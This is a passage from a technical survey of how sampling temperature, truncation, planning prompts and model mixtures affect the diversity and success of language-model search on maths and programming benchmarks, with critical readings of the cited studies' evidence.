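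Five times as many attempts from one model added only 1.4 points on Mathlib, so the variety between models helped much more than extra samples. The comparison doesn't show that the different widths produced this variety, because five models trained separately with the standard loss would also differ, and the baseline uses only one such model.

### Breadth or depth

A search can use its compute for breadth, trying many different openings, or for depth, developing a few of them further. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) argues that low-diversity models gain from refining a few attempts, which often harms high-diversity base models.

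Their argument starts with a search that uses some of its N samples to find the best approach and the rest to make further attempts with it. Suppose N is 16, the best approach succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the others succeed in 0.5%. A narrow model that uses the best approach in 60% of its samples needs three samples to have a 90% chance of finding it. It can use up to five samples for this before the search does worse than 16 independent samples. A varied model that uses the best approach in only 5% of its samples would need 45 samples for the same chance, which is more than the 16 available.

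This calculation assumes that the search recognizes the best approach as soon as it appears. It also favours the narrow model by assuming that its usual approach is good. If the narrow model used the best approach in 5% of its samples and a bad one in the other 95%, it would need the same 45 samples.

Choraria and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 very hard mathematics problems. In their search, the model writes 32 short openings, of which the search keeps six that look different. The rest of a 16-answer budget is used to improve on failed attempts. One version branches off from a failed attempt at tokens where the model was uncertain, while the other has the model criticize the attempt and try again. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once.

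| Model | 16 independent samples | Branching at uncertain tokens | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3-30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
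| Nemotron-3-30B, post-trained | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

All five post-trained models improved, and two of the three base models got much worse. But the OLMo base model also improved, which contradicts the claim by Choraria and colleagues that the pattern holds throughout. The large improvement for the post-trained Nemotron model is partly an artefact, because its independent answers often ran out of tokens before reaching a result.

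The main reason for the pattern may be how much room each model had to improve, rather than diversity. Every model that solved less than 90% of the problems with independent samples gained from refinement. Of the three that solved more, two did worse with refinement and one barely changed.

The direct measurements of diversity are inconclusive. Base models had higher Vendi scores than their instruct versions in all three families, but the gap was smallest for Qwen, whose base model lost the most from refinement. Much of the base models' variety also came from wrong answers.

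The same search did not help in training. Choraria and colleagues used the version that branches at uncertain tokens to generate answers for reinforcement learning with Qwen3-1.7B. The base model reached a best accuracy of 16% with this search and 27% with independent samples. The post-trained model reached 59% and 61%, respectively.

These results are a reason to try depth on a post-trained model, especially when its attempts fail because of mistakes in carrying out a workable approach. Drawing fewer independent samples loses little if the extra ones would have been near-copies. Breadth is the safer default for a base model, because drawing fewer samples is more likely to lose useful alternatives. If a narrow model keeps producing an approach that cannot work, refining its attempts won't help, and the search needs another source of candidates, such as a prompt for different approaches or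 a second model.

### Temperature and mixed models in tree search

In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared raising the temperature with using a mixture of models in Monte Carlo tree search. (This is not the team of Yang, Li and Holtzman that measured the branching factor.) Each step in their search is a smaller question and its answer. They first ran the search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone, at five temperatures from 0.25 to 1.25.

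As the temperature increased, the wording of the search paths became more varied, and accuracy rose and then fell. The best temperature differed between the two benchmarks, so a setting tuned on one kind of problem may not suit another. A mixture of four models at its default settings was more accurate than the single model at any of the five temperatures.

The mixture combined Llama with three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a simpler comparison with about the same number of model calls, letting all four propose steps raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.6% on MATH-500 and from 77.6% to 79.0% on average over four benchmarks. With a larger set of possible actions, including rephrasing the question, the gain on MATH-500 was greater, from 59.0% to 63.2%.

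On MATH-500, Llama was the most accurate of the four models when each wrote a single answer (41.6%, compared with 24.2% to 40.0% for the others), so the gain did not come from adding stronger models. On two of the other three benchmarks, all or most of the added models were more accurate than Llama, which may explain part of the improvement there.

Yang and colleagues also had the models read all the proposed answers to a smaller question and write improved ones. With both changes, accuracy on MATH-500 reached 56.6%. Replacing the four proposing models with one lowered the benchmark average by 1.2 points, while using only one model to combine the answers lowered it by 0.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from varied candidates, though differences this small on a few hundred problems could partly be due to chance.

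## When extra randomness finds new solutions

On some hard problems, a model finds its few correct answers at one temperature and not at another. This suggests that extra randomness can reach solutions that more samples at the usual temperature would miss, even if most unlikely tokens lead to errors. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, who checked for lucky guesses at very large sample sizes, make the strongest case for this, but their case depends heavily on how many samples each side of the comparison gets.

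### Pooling samples from many temperatures

Wu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each problem, they drew 1,024 answers at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. They counted a problem as solved if any of these roughly 12,300 answers was correct, and compared the result with that from 1,024 answers at a temperature of 0.6.

The problems came from two years of the AIME competition (30 problems each), the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and 200 from Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. The table gives the share of problems solved at T = 0.6 and with all temperatures pooled.

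| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500, hardest | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% → 80.0% | 60.0% → 66.7% | 97.0% → 97.8% | 32.6% → 40.0% | 93.0% → 95.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7% → 76.7% | 60.0% → 73.3% | 95.5% → 98.5% | 36.0% → 40.0% | 83.0% → 92.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.3% → 50.0% | 46.7% → 50.0% | 92.5% → 95.5% | 29.7% → 35.4% | 37.0% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.3% → 30.0% | 20.0% → 36.7% | 88.1% → 94.0% | 25.7% → 31.4% | 71.5% → 82.5% |

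The average gain was 7.3 points. No single temperature was best for every problem. On one AIME problem, for example, the 4-billion-parameter model needed 128 samples at T = 1.1, but 256 at T = 0.7, to be almost certain to produce a correct answer. Temperature hardly changed the average accuracy of a single sample, because easy problems dominate that average and the model solves them at any setting, so differences appeared only with many samples.

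Wu and colleagues also asked whether pooling can replace reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. At a single temperature, the trained model stayed ahead at every sample count. When they pooled Qwen3-4B's samples across temperatures from 0 to 1.4, the two models tied, each failing on three of the 30 problems.

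That comparison favours Qwen3-4B, because the trained model sampled only at T = 1.4, the setting its developers suggest. If every temperature contributed the stated 128 samples, Qwen3-4B also had about 14 times as many attempts. The suggested setting is higher than any in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues on another RL-trained model, which stopped at T = 0.8.

Pooling answers across temperatures takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues designed a voting rule that stops early on easy problems. In each round, the model generates one answer at each temperature. Sampling stops once the same answer has at least 80% of the votes at every temperature. The method also leaves out the three lowest temperatures, because sampling at higher temperatures found nearly everything that sampling at those three did.

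This saved 27% to 46% of the computation, averaged over the five benchmarks. Much of the saving comes from omitting three of the 12 temperatures, which saves 25% before any vote. Three of the models lost between 0.2 and 1.1 points on average compared with full pooling. Qwen3-1.7B lost 2.6, nearly all of it on Hi-ToM, where its score fell from 55% to 42%. As with Bahuguna's early-stopping rule, agreement on a wrong answer can end the sampling.

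### More temperatures or more samples

In the main comparison, the pool must solve at least as many problems as the 1,024 samples at T = 0.6, because it includes them. It is also 12 times as large, so it can solve more problems even if varying the temperature doesn't help. For example, a model that solves a problem on average once in 2,000 samples at every temperature has a 40% chance of solving it with 1,024 samples and a 99.8% chance with the whole pool.

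Wu and colleagues made one comparison with nearly equal budgets, for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. Increasing the number of samples at T = 0.7 from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems after GPT-5 filtered out lucky guesses, while pooling temperatures added 6.7 points, or two problems. The table's gain of 13.3 points is four problems, so half of it disappears when compared with a similar number of samples at T = 0.7.

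A difference of two problems is weak evidence. If a model solved a problem on average once in 10,000 samples at every temperature, 13,312 samples at T = 0.7 would miss it 26% of the time, and the pool would find it about 70% of the time. Nearly one time in five, only the pool would solve the problem, by chance. A few such problems among the 30 could produce the whole difference.

Wu and colleagues' case study has the same weakness. The problem is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. The function is zero exactly when sin(5x) is a multiple of 1/7, so a sound solution counts the values of x for each multiple. The model did this in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 but never at T = 0.9, where it typically guessed from approximate crossing points.

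If the success rate stayed at 2 in 1,024, a new batch of 1,024 samples would still contain no correct answer about 13% of the time. If two successes fall at random into two batches of equal size, both land in the same batch half the time. If a problem has this success rate at all 12 temperatures, there is an 82% chance that at least one temperature will produce no correct answers. Some apparent preferences for particular temperatures will therefore be noise. Ten times as many samples at both temperatures would settle this case, because equal success rates would then produce about 20 correct answers at each.

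The AIME results also depend on GPT-5's grading. For every problem that a model solved in at most 32 of 1,024 samples, GPT-5 compared the reasoning with human solutions and rejected flawed attempts. A larger pool of samples can contain more flawed attempts for GPT-5 to accept by mistake. On Hi-ToM, the smallest model scored 71.5% at T = 0.6 and the next larger one scored 37.0%, which is hard to explain if the test measures reasoning. Wu and colleagues suspect that weaker models sometimes solve it for spurious reasons. The programming results are the least likely to reflect lucky guesses, but they have no equal-budget comparison.

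### A comparison at equal budgets

In a decisive test, researchers would give both methods the same number of samples and choose the single temperature using a separate set of problems. They would test the methods on hundreds of problems that a model can't solve by guessing, and draw fresh samples for every problem that only one temperature seemed to solve.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) comes close to this. The study tested four models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. With that many samples, the researchers could estimate a success rate for each problem and temperature, instead of recording only whether the model ever succeeded.

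They used these rates to calculate the best way to divide a budget of samples among temperatures. If a problem fails with probability fⱼ at temperature j, and the plan draws Kⱼ samples there, the chance that every sample fails is the product of all the fⱼ^Kⱼ. If Kⱼ can be fractional, the average of this chance over problems has a single minimum, so a computer can find the best plan quickly.

The best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some number of samples. But choosing a single temperature to suit the number of samples removed most of that advantage. An even split across temperatures, which Wu and colleagues use, did slightly worse than the well-chosen single temperature.

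Different problems did have different best temperatures, as Wu and colleagues had found, but this matters less because the ranges of efficient temperatures overlap. Orly and colleagues count a temperature as efficient for a problem if the success rate there is at least half of that problem's best rate. These ranges narrow and overlap less as problems get harder, but only with the logarithm of the difficulty.

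The factor of one half arises because splitting samples evenly between two temperatures halves the number each problem gets at its best temperature. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, each with a success rate of 1%, and almost no chance of success at the other's best temperature. Splitting 200 samples per problem evenly between the two temperatures gives each problem 100 useful attempts and a 63% chance of a solution. Using all 200 at a compromise temperature raises that chance to 70% if the success rate there is 0.6% for both problems, but lowers it to 55% if the rate is 0.4%. For small success rates, splitting is better only when the success rate at the compromise temperature is less than half the best rate.

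This is better evidence than the original pooling result, and it suggests that much of the original gain came from a larger budget and a poorly chosen baseline. The evidence is weakest for the rarest successes, because 1,500 samples at each temperature are too few to estimate a success rate of 1 in 5,000 precisely, and the problems that Wu and colleagues call hard are the ones a model solves once or twice in a thousand attempts. An even split across temperatures is still a reasonable choice for users who can't tune the temperature, because some of the samples will be drawn at useful temperatures.

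### Why larger budgets favour higher temperatures

Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that a single problem's pass@k is always highest at the temperature where one sample is most likely to be correct. The best temperature for that problem is therefore the same for one sample and for a thousand. The best temperature for Codex did rise with the number of samples, but the usual explanation, that a large budget rewards diversity, can't be right for any single problem.

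The best temperature can therefore change with the number of samples simply because a benchmark mixes problems that respond differently to temperature. Jeong's example has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. As the temperature t rises from 0 to 1, the success rate falls as 0.60 − 0.30t on easy problems and rises as 0.25 + 0.15t on hard ones. With one or two samples, the best temperature is 0 because raising it lowers success on easy problems more than it raises success on hard ones. With more samples, the model solves nearly all the easy problems, so the score depends mainly on the hard ones. The best temperature is 0.32 for three samples, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten, and it approaches 0.78 as the number of samples grows.

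The best temperature does not always rise with the number of samples. In another of Jeong's examples, only a fifth of the problems are easy, and the best temperature falls from 1 towards 0.42 as the number of samples grows. Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall if two conditions hold. First, raising the temperature must always help low-success problems proportionally more, or hurt them less. Second, each pass@k curve must have a single peak. The paper contains no experiments, so whether real models meet the first condition is an open question. The second has some support, because Orly and colleagues found a single peak for nearly every individual problem, although an average of single-peaked curves can have several peaks.

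Orly and colleagues show that the best temperature for a given sample budget depends mainly on the problems that take roughly that many samples to solve. They measure a problem's hardness as the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of success, and an extra sample helps most when the hardness equals the budget. With a budget of 100 samples, the problems that matter are mainly those needing between about 30 and 600. The model solves easier problems at almost any temperature and rarely solves harder ones.

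A problem that a model solves once in 300 attempts can justify a higher temperature for someone drawing several hundred samples, but not for someone drawing five. Tuning is also simpler because the problems used to choose the temperature don't have to match the original mix of difficulties closely. When Orly and colleagues distorted that mix, even large distortions usually reduced performance on the original mix by less than 10%.

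### Where the benefit stops

Programming experiments give a rough idea of which sampling temperatures are useful. *S∗: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on LiveCodeBench. The share of problems with at least one correct program rose as the temperature went from 0.2 to 0.7. At 0.95 the share was about the same as at 0.7 or lower, with a clear drop for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Each experiment was run only once, so small differences between neighbouring temperatures mean little.

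The best temperature also depends on the model. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) tested 13 models on 200 MATH problems with majority voting and 13 on 100 programming problems with unit tests. For each model, they recorded the range of temperatures at which accuracy with 128 samples was within 2 points of the model's best. For voting on MATH, this range was 0.3 to 0.7 for the base model Mistral-7B, 0.5 to 0.7 for its instruction-tuned version, and 0.5 to 1.5 for a version fine-tuned on mathematics.

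Models with lower entropy on a task generally did best at higher temperatures. The correlation between entropy and best temperature was −0.90 in mathematics and −0.78 in programming, which seems to support raising the temperature of a confident model. But the fine-tuned Mistral model did about as well at 0.5 as at 1.5, so the extra randomness neither helped nor hurt it much. Du and colleagues also limited sampling on MATH to the 20 most likely tokens, which removes most of the unlikely tokens that make high temperatures risky.

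Du and colleagues' method, TURN, chooses a temperature without labelled answers. It generates a few answers at each of several temperatures and measures the average entropy per token. As the temperature increases, entropy rises slowly at first and then sharply. TURN finds the temperature at which the curve of the logarithm of entropy starts to bend upwards, which they call the entropy turning point. For best-of-n, it adds 0.1 to this temperature, because best-of-n needs only one good sample and can tolerate more bad ones.

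The sudden rise in entropy happens partly because the text itself goes wrong at high temperature, not only because the distribution is flatter. When Du and colleagues recalculated the entropy at higher temperatures along text produced by greedy decoding, it stayed low. It rose sharply only when the model continued from its own high-temperature text.

They explain this with a model in which each error makes another more likely. If the chance of a bad token is p, one bad token raises it to 1 − (1 − p)^α for the next step, with α greater than 1, and a good token lowers it again, though never below its starting value. With α = 2, a 1% error rate becomes about 2% after one bad token and about 4% after another. At low temperatures the text usually recovers, but above a certain temperature bad tokens arrive too quickly for the model to recover.

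TURN's choice fell within the near-best range for 12 of the 13 models in mathematics and 11 of 13 in programming. A fixed temperature of 0.7 would also have been in that range for 12 models in mathematics, and 0.9 would have been for 12 in programming. But TURN needs no labelled data to find out whether a task calls for 0.7 or 0.9. It was also slightly more accurate. Compared with the best temperature for each model, it lost an average of 0.3 points in mathematics and 0.6 in programming, while the best fixed temperatures lost 0.8 and 0.9 points. About 40 generated answers per temperature were enough to estimate the turning point.

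### Steps that cannot tolerate a bad token

Long outputs are more likely to fail because small error rates compound. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an unrecoverable mistake, a 300-token output avoids such mistakes 97% of the time, but a 30,000-token output does so only 5% of the time.

Coding agents are a hard test of this because they issue long series of commands, and one malformed command can end a run. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model try to fix real software issues, with up to 500 steps per issue. The table shows the share of 50 issues it resolved under different truncation rules, all applied after temperature scaling.

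| Truncation rule | What it keeps | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tokens | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | The top tokens covering 90% of the probability | 46% | 0% |
| Top-H at 0.4 | A set with under 40% of the full entropy | 56% | 18% |
| Min-p at 0.1 | Tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability | 46% | 48% |
| P-less | Tokens at least as likely as the chance that two random draws match | 48% | 58% |
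| Top-nσ | Tokens with logits within one standard deviation of the highest | 52% | 52% |

At T = 1, none of the other methods differed significantly from top-p. At T = 1.5, top-p resolved none of the 50 issues, while min-p, P-less and top-nσ each resolved at least 24. Top-nσ is the most stable because it keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Dividing all the logits by T scales their standard deviation and their distance from the top logit by the same factor.

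These results show that strict truncation makes high temperatures safe, but not that high temperatures help. In long stories by ten models, top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, and temperature has no effect when only one token is kept. Roush and colleagues also measured success in single attempts, not over many samples. The rise from 48% to 58% for P-less is a difference of five issues, which could easily be chance.

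A method could add randomness only at steps where a mistake is unlikely. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small classifier that reads the model's internal state before each token. If the classifier predicts a high risk of a mistake, the method picks the most likely token. Otherwise, it samples at a high temperature with min-p.

They define the risk at a step as the accuracy of finishing the answer greedily, minus the expected accuracy after sampling one token and then continuing greedily. To label training examples, they tried each of the most likely next tokens and finished the answer greedily from there. In one word problem about sports equipment, greedy decoding produced 20 as the cost of a pair of cleats and reached the right total, while sampling 30 at that position led to a wrong total.

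On grade-school and pre-algebra problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method produced correct answers with more varied wording than min-p alone at the same accuracy, especially at high temperatures. A score that combines accuracy and variety over all temperatures rose from 0.38 to 0.42 on GSM8K, from 0.40 to 0.47 on a reworked version of GSM8K, and from 0.25 to 0.30 on pre-algebra. At T = 1, the classifier chose greedy decoding for 2% of tokens on GSM8K but 37% on pre-algebra, so the share of risky steps varies a lot between tasks.

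This method seems unlikely to help search solve problems that a model gets wrong. Troshin and colleagues trained the classifier only on problems that greedy decoding had solved, so it learned to protect steps that were already right. When the greedy answer is wrong, the classifier might protect the mistaken step. The researchers measured variety in wording and did not count newly solved problems.

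### Higher entropy without better results

If a search does poorly because its samples have become too similar, restoring their randomness should improve the results. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests this on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The task is to write a program that finds a function whose largest overlap with shifted copies of its complement is as small as possible. A computer can score every attempt exactly, and only the best one counts.

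One of their methods was evolution strategies, which makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores their answers, and shifts the model's weights towards those of the better copies. On a related problem of packing circles into a square, this raised the average score but not the best one. The entropy of the answers also fell in several versions of the method, so lost variety seemed a likely reason that the best score had not improved.

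Beck and colleagues then raised the temperature whenever entropy fell below its starting value, either adding 0.05 to it or multiplying it by 1.05. Both rules kept the entropy up, but neither significantly improved the best score on the Erdős problem. Yue and colleagues got a similar result when they matched the entropy of an RL-trained model to that of its starting model.

This is a useful but small negative control. It covers one problem and one 24-billion-parameter model, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison runs already used T = 1.05, so they differed little from the adjusted runs. In preliminary tests of ordinary repeated sampling on the Erdős and circle problems, the best scores were better at T = 1.0 than at 0.5 or 1.1, so the useful temperature range ended not far above the default.

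Changing the starting point of each attempt did help. The paper's simplest method, Hill Sampling, keeps the best program so far and samples edits to it. On circle packing, it clearly beat repeated sampling from the original program. Adding the temperature rule to Hill Sampling gave no significant advantage on the Erdős problem.

### When a higher temperature is worth trying

Jeong gives an exact condition for a simplified kind of temperature that acts on whole answers, so that an answer with score s has a weight of exp(s / T). The rate at which the success probability p changes with temperature is then

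d(log p) / dT = (average score of all answers − average score of correct answers) / T²

where both averages are over the answers the model produces at temperature T. A higher temperature helps when correct answers have lower scores than the average answer, and hurts when they have higher ones. This explains why the same change helps a model that is confidently wrong and harms one that is right.

This may also be why the success rate on a problem has a single peak as temperature rises. A higher temperature produces more low-scoring nonsense, which lowers the average score of the sampled outputs. If the correct answers all have about the same score, the average eventually drops below it, and raising the temperature further makes them less likely. Correct answers ranked just below a wrong top answer become more likely before that point, but those ranked very low gain little before most samples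 are nonsense.

Orly and colleagues found a group of problems on which greedy decoding fails but sampling works best at a temperature barely above zero, where the success rate is fairly high. A little randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong first choice. These problems are easy to solve with a few samples, so they justify some randomness but not a high temperature.

Picking out rare solutions also requires a very reliable verifier. If 2 of 1,024 samples are right and a verifier accepts both of them along with 1% of the wrong ones (about ten), a random choice among the accepted samples is right only about 16% of the time. For that choice to be right more than half the time, the verifier has to accept fewer than about 1 in 500 wrong answers.

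Choosing among programs is difficult even when a system can run them. On CodeContests programming problems, Li, Cao and colleagues had a language model write test inputs designed to tell two candidate programs apart, then judge the results of running them. With candidates from OpenAI's o1-mini, this method solved 48.5% of the problems, while always choosing the best candidate would have solved 58.2%.

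The model's own uncertainty can't reliably identify correct answers. Wu and colleagues found that, at higher temperatures, correct answers to easy problems had lower average entropy than wrong ones. On a hard problem with only two correct answers in 1,024, entropy did not distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. Discarding uncertain answers could therefore remove the rare solutions that a higher temperature was meant to find.

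With a strict verifier and hundreds of samples per problem, the evidence favours testing a few temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.0 on a small set of similar problems, then using the one that works best at the planned number of samples. Higher temperatures make sense mainly with strict truncation or short answers. Tuning helps little with only a handful of samples, because temperature has a weak effect on problems a model can solve in a few attempts. A hosted model may not accept a temperature setting, so users should check the developer's current documentation first.

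## Varying the approach instead of the tokens

Raising the temperature produces a new approach only when the model happens to sample an unlikely token that starts one. Instead, the model can first describe several approaches, then write a full solution for each at an ordinary temperature. In the earlier example, where a tempting method never works and a less obvious one works half the time, 16 ordinary samples had about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. If the model lists four methods and writes four solutions with each, the chance is about 94% when the list includes the less obvious method and close to zero when it doesn't.

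### Two ways to list approaches

Verbalized sampling prompts a model to give several possible answers in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Verbalized Sampling*. They attribute much of the loss of diversity in post-training to a tendency to favour familiar text among the people who compare answers for preference tuning.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, apply verbalized sampling to approaches instead of finished answers. They compare it with their own method, GROOT, which organizes the approaches in a tree. For programming problems, both methods have two stages:

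- **Planning.** With verbalized sampling, the model describes four approaches in prose and gives each a probability. With GROOT, it first writes a decision tree, whose main branches are different strategies and whose smaller branches are choices within a strategy. It then picks four paths through the tree that combine variety with a good chance of success, and describes each path in prose.
- **Solving.** In four separate calls, the model receives the problem and one of the approaches, and writes its reasoning and a program.

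Any two GROOT paths must split somewhere in the tree, but verbalized sampling can produce the same approach twice. Gurung and colleagues wanted to train on the solutions, so they also told the model to write as if it had found the approach itself, and they discarded solutions that mentioned the plan. A search that only needs a correct answer could skip both steps.

### One problem, three ways of sampling

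One of their examples is a railway problem with up to 500 cities in a row and up to 200,000 trains, each running from one city to another. The program must answer up to 100,000 queries, each asking how many trains run entirely between cities p and q. A fast solution counts the trains for every pair of start and end cities and builds a table of running totals. Each query then takes one subtraction: the number of trains that end at or before q, minus the number of those that start before p.

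When Gurung and colleagues gave the problem directly to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, none of its eight programs was correct. The one included in their paper checks every train for every query, which can take 20 billion checks.

GROOT's tree had four main branches: check the trains directly, use a structure for two-dimensional range queries, sort the trains and queries and process them in order, or use binary search. The model wrote one program for each branch, and three were correct. With verbalized sampling, the model proposed four approaches with stated probabilities that added up to 1.40. The approach with a stated probability of 0.95 failed, and only the one with 0.10 led to a correct program.

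The programs did not always follow the plans. GROOT's first plan was the direct check, with a note that it would be too slow for the largest inputs, but the correct program written from this plan sorted the trains and kept running counts. The correct program from verbalized sampling used the table of running totals, although its plan described a sweep through the cities in order. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the model consider the input size before it writes code, rather than from variety. Reusing a single plan for all four programs would help separate the two explanations.

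### Drawing samples

Gurung and colleagues compared the methods on 1,833 hard programming problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They counted how many problems each method solved at least once.

| Method | Samples per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, T = 0.85 | 4 | 42 |
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1.5 | 4 | 60 |
| GROOT | 4 | 155 |
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1.5 | 64 | 379 |

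Verbalized sampling did about as well as GROOT. It solved an average of 143 to 162 problems across several solving temperatures, depending on the planning temperature.

Gurung and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling at T = 1.5 would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT's four. They scale the 64-sample result down linearly, which overstates the number because early samples add more to the result than later ones. Fitting a power law to the results for 4 and 64 samples gives about 17.

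These budgets exclude the planning call. By the paper's estimate, including it brings total compute to roughly 1.25 times that of ordinary sampling, which is too small an increase to explain the gap. With a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, eight ordinary samples solved 97 of its own set of hard problems, while four samples solved 115 with GROOT and 137 with verbalized sampling.

The choice of problems favours the new methods. The problems were chosen because ordinary sampling almost always fails on them, so a method that was no better overall but solved different problems would also score higher. The results show that planning finds solutions that ordinary sampling rarely finds, but not that it would solve more problems on an unfiltered benchmark.

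Planning and solving can also use different temperatures. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of problems GROOT solved from 146 to 169, averaged over solving temperatures. Raising the solving temperature helped only up to 1.0. This fits the earlier evidence about tokens, since an odd word in a prose plan does less damage than an odd token in a program.

High temperature did much better in their second task, planning the next passage of a novel, where a loose plan can tolerate much more randomness than a program can. They drew 16 plans for each of 6,295 passages and scored each plan by how much it helped the model predict the real text. At the lowest of three thresholds, ordinary sampling found a good enough plan for 1,921 passages at the usual temperature and 5,326 at T = 1.5. GROOT and verbalized sampling each found one for about 2,800 passages at the usual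 temperature and, like ordinary sampling, about 5,300 at T = 1.5.

### Training on the samples

The same study also fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions that each method had found. At test time, the trained models received only the problem, with no planning stage, so this experiment does not test whether planning helps a search. Unlike the coverage-based loss for best-of-n, this training uses the standard objective and changes only the examples.

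The table shows results on two benchmarks not used in training, again only for problems the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

| Source of the training solutions | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling at T = 1.5, 4 per problem | 0.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
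| Ordinary sampling at T = 1.5, 64 per problem | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| GROOT, 4 per problem | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Verbalized sampling, 4 per problem | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |

The number of correct examples does not explain the difference. The GROOT set had 220 correct examples and the verbalized-sampling set had 194, while sampling 64 times at T = 1.5 produced 1,080. Training only on wrong solutions from the two planning methods still gave a pass@64 of 12.8% and 14.8%.

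On the complete benchmarks, where selecting hard problems no longer affects the results, the gains are smaller but still clear. Pass@64 was 34.3% for the original model, 36.0% after training on 64 samples at T = 1.5, 40.9% with GROOT and 42.0% with verbalized sampling. Pass@1 fell slightly, from 21.8% to 20.6% and 20.9%.

Gurung and colleagues credit the improvement to the diversity of approaches, but the trained models also wrote much longer answers. On the training problems, 28% of the GROOT model's answers and 33% of the verbalized-sampling model's reached the 8,000-token limit, compared with 3% for the original model. Longer reasoning could explain part of the gain and would also explain why wrong solutions were useful training data. Gurung and colleagues did not count the approaches in the trained models' answers, which would be a more direct test. The longer answers probably also explain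 the drop in pass@1, since with a 16,000-token limit both models scored slightly higher than the model trained on four ordinary samples.

Reinforcement learning preserved the advantage for Qwen but not for Nemotron. On the hard problems, Qwen's pass@64 after reinforcement learning was 18.0% when it started from the GROOT model, 16.0% from the verbalized-sampling model and 10.9% from the model trained on four ordinary samples. For Nemotron, the figures were 31.0%, 33.6% and 33.3%, in the same order, and the only benefit of the varied training data was faster learning.

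### Changing the prompt for each sample

The ideas can also come from outside the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, gave GPT-4o-mini each problem 100 times, with a different hint in the prompt each time. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer for each source of hints.

| Benchmark | No hints | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | Four models |
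|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

The MMLU-Pro result is weak evidence about reasoning because the questions are multiple choice with up to ten options, so 100 random guesses would almost always include the right one. HumanEval is a better test, and the largest gain there is seven problems out of 164.

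That gain is also measured against sampling at a temperature of 0.6. When Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval, ordinary sampling improved too. Its best result was only 1.3% (about two problems) below the best result with GPT-3.5's hints and 2.6% (about four problems) below the best with a set of general problem-solving instructions.

Using different prompts helps when they succeed on different problems. Suppose prompt A solves one problem in 10% of samples and never solves another, while prompt B does the reverse. Twenty samples with either prompt alone solve 44% of the two problems on average, and ten with each solve 65%. But if prompt B solves neither problem, splitting the samples solves only 33%, compared with 44% for prompt A alone. Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between diversity and fidelity, in which the prompts must lead to different attempts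 without making the average attempt much worse.

Their experiments fit this description. Hints about the problem itself worked best, while ideas for baking recipes or a repeat of the question did not help. Adding nonsense verse barely changed the results on a set of simple programming problems (81.6% compared with 82.1%). Using 100 different hints worked better than using one hint 100 times. Hints from a stronger model were more useful.

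Hints did not reliably improve majority voting on MATH, since one extra right answer rarely changes which answer is most common. Wang and colleagues also report gains when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. But on MATH they counted a problem as solved if any of the ten highest-scoring answers was right, which does not test whether the judge can pick a single correct answer.

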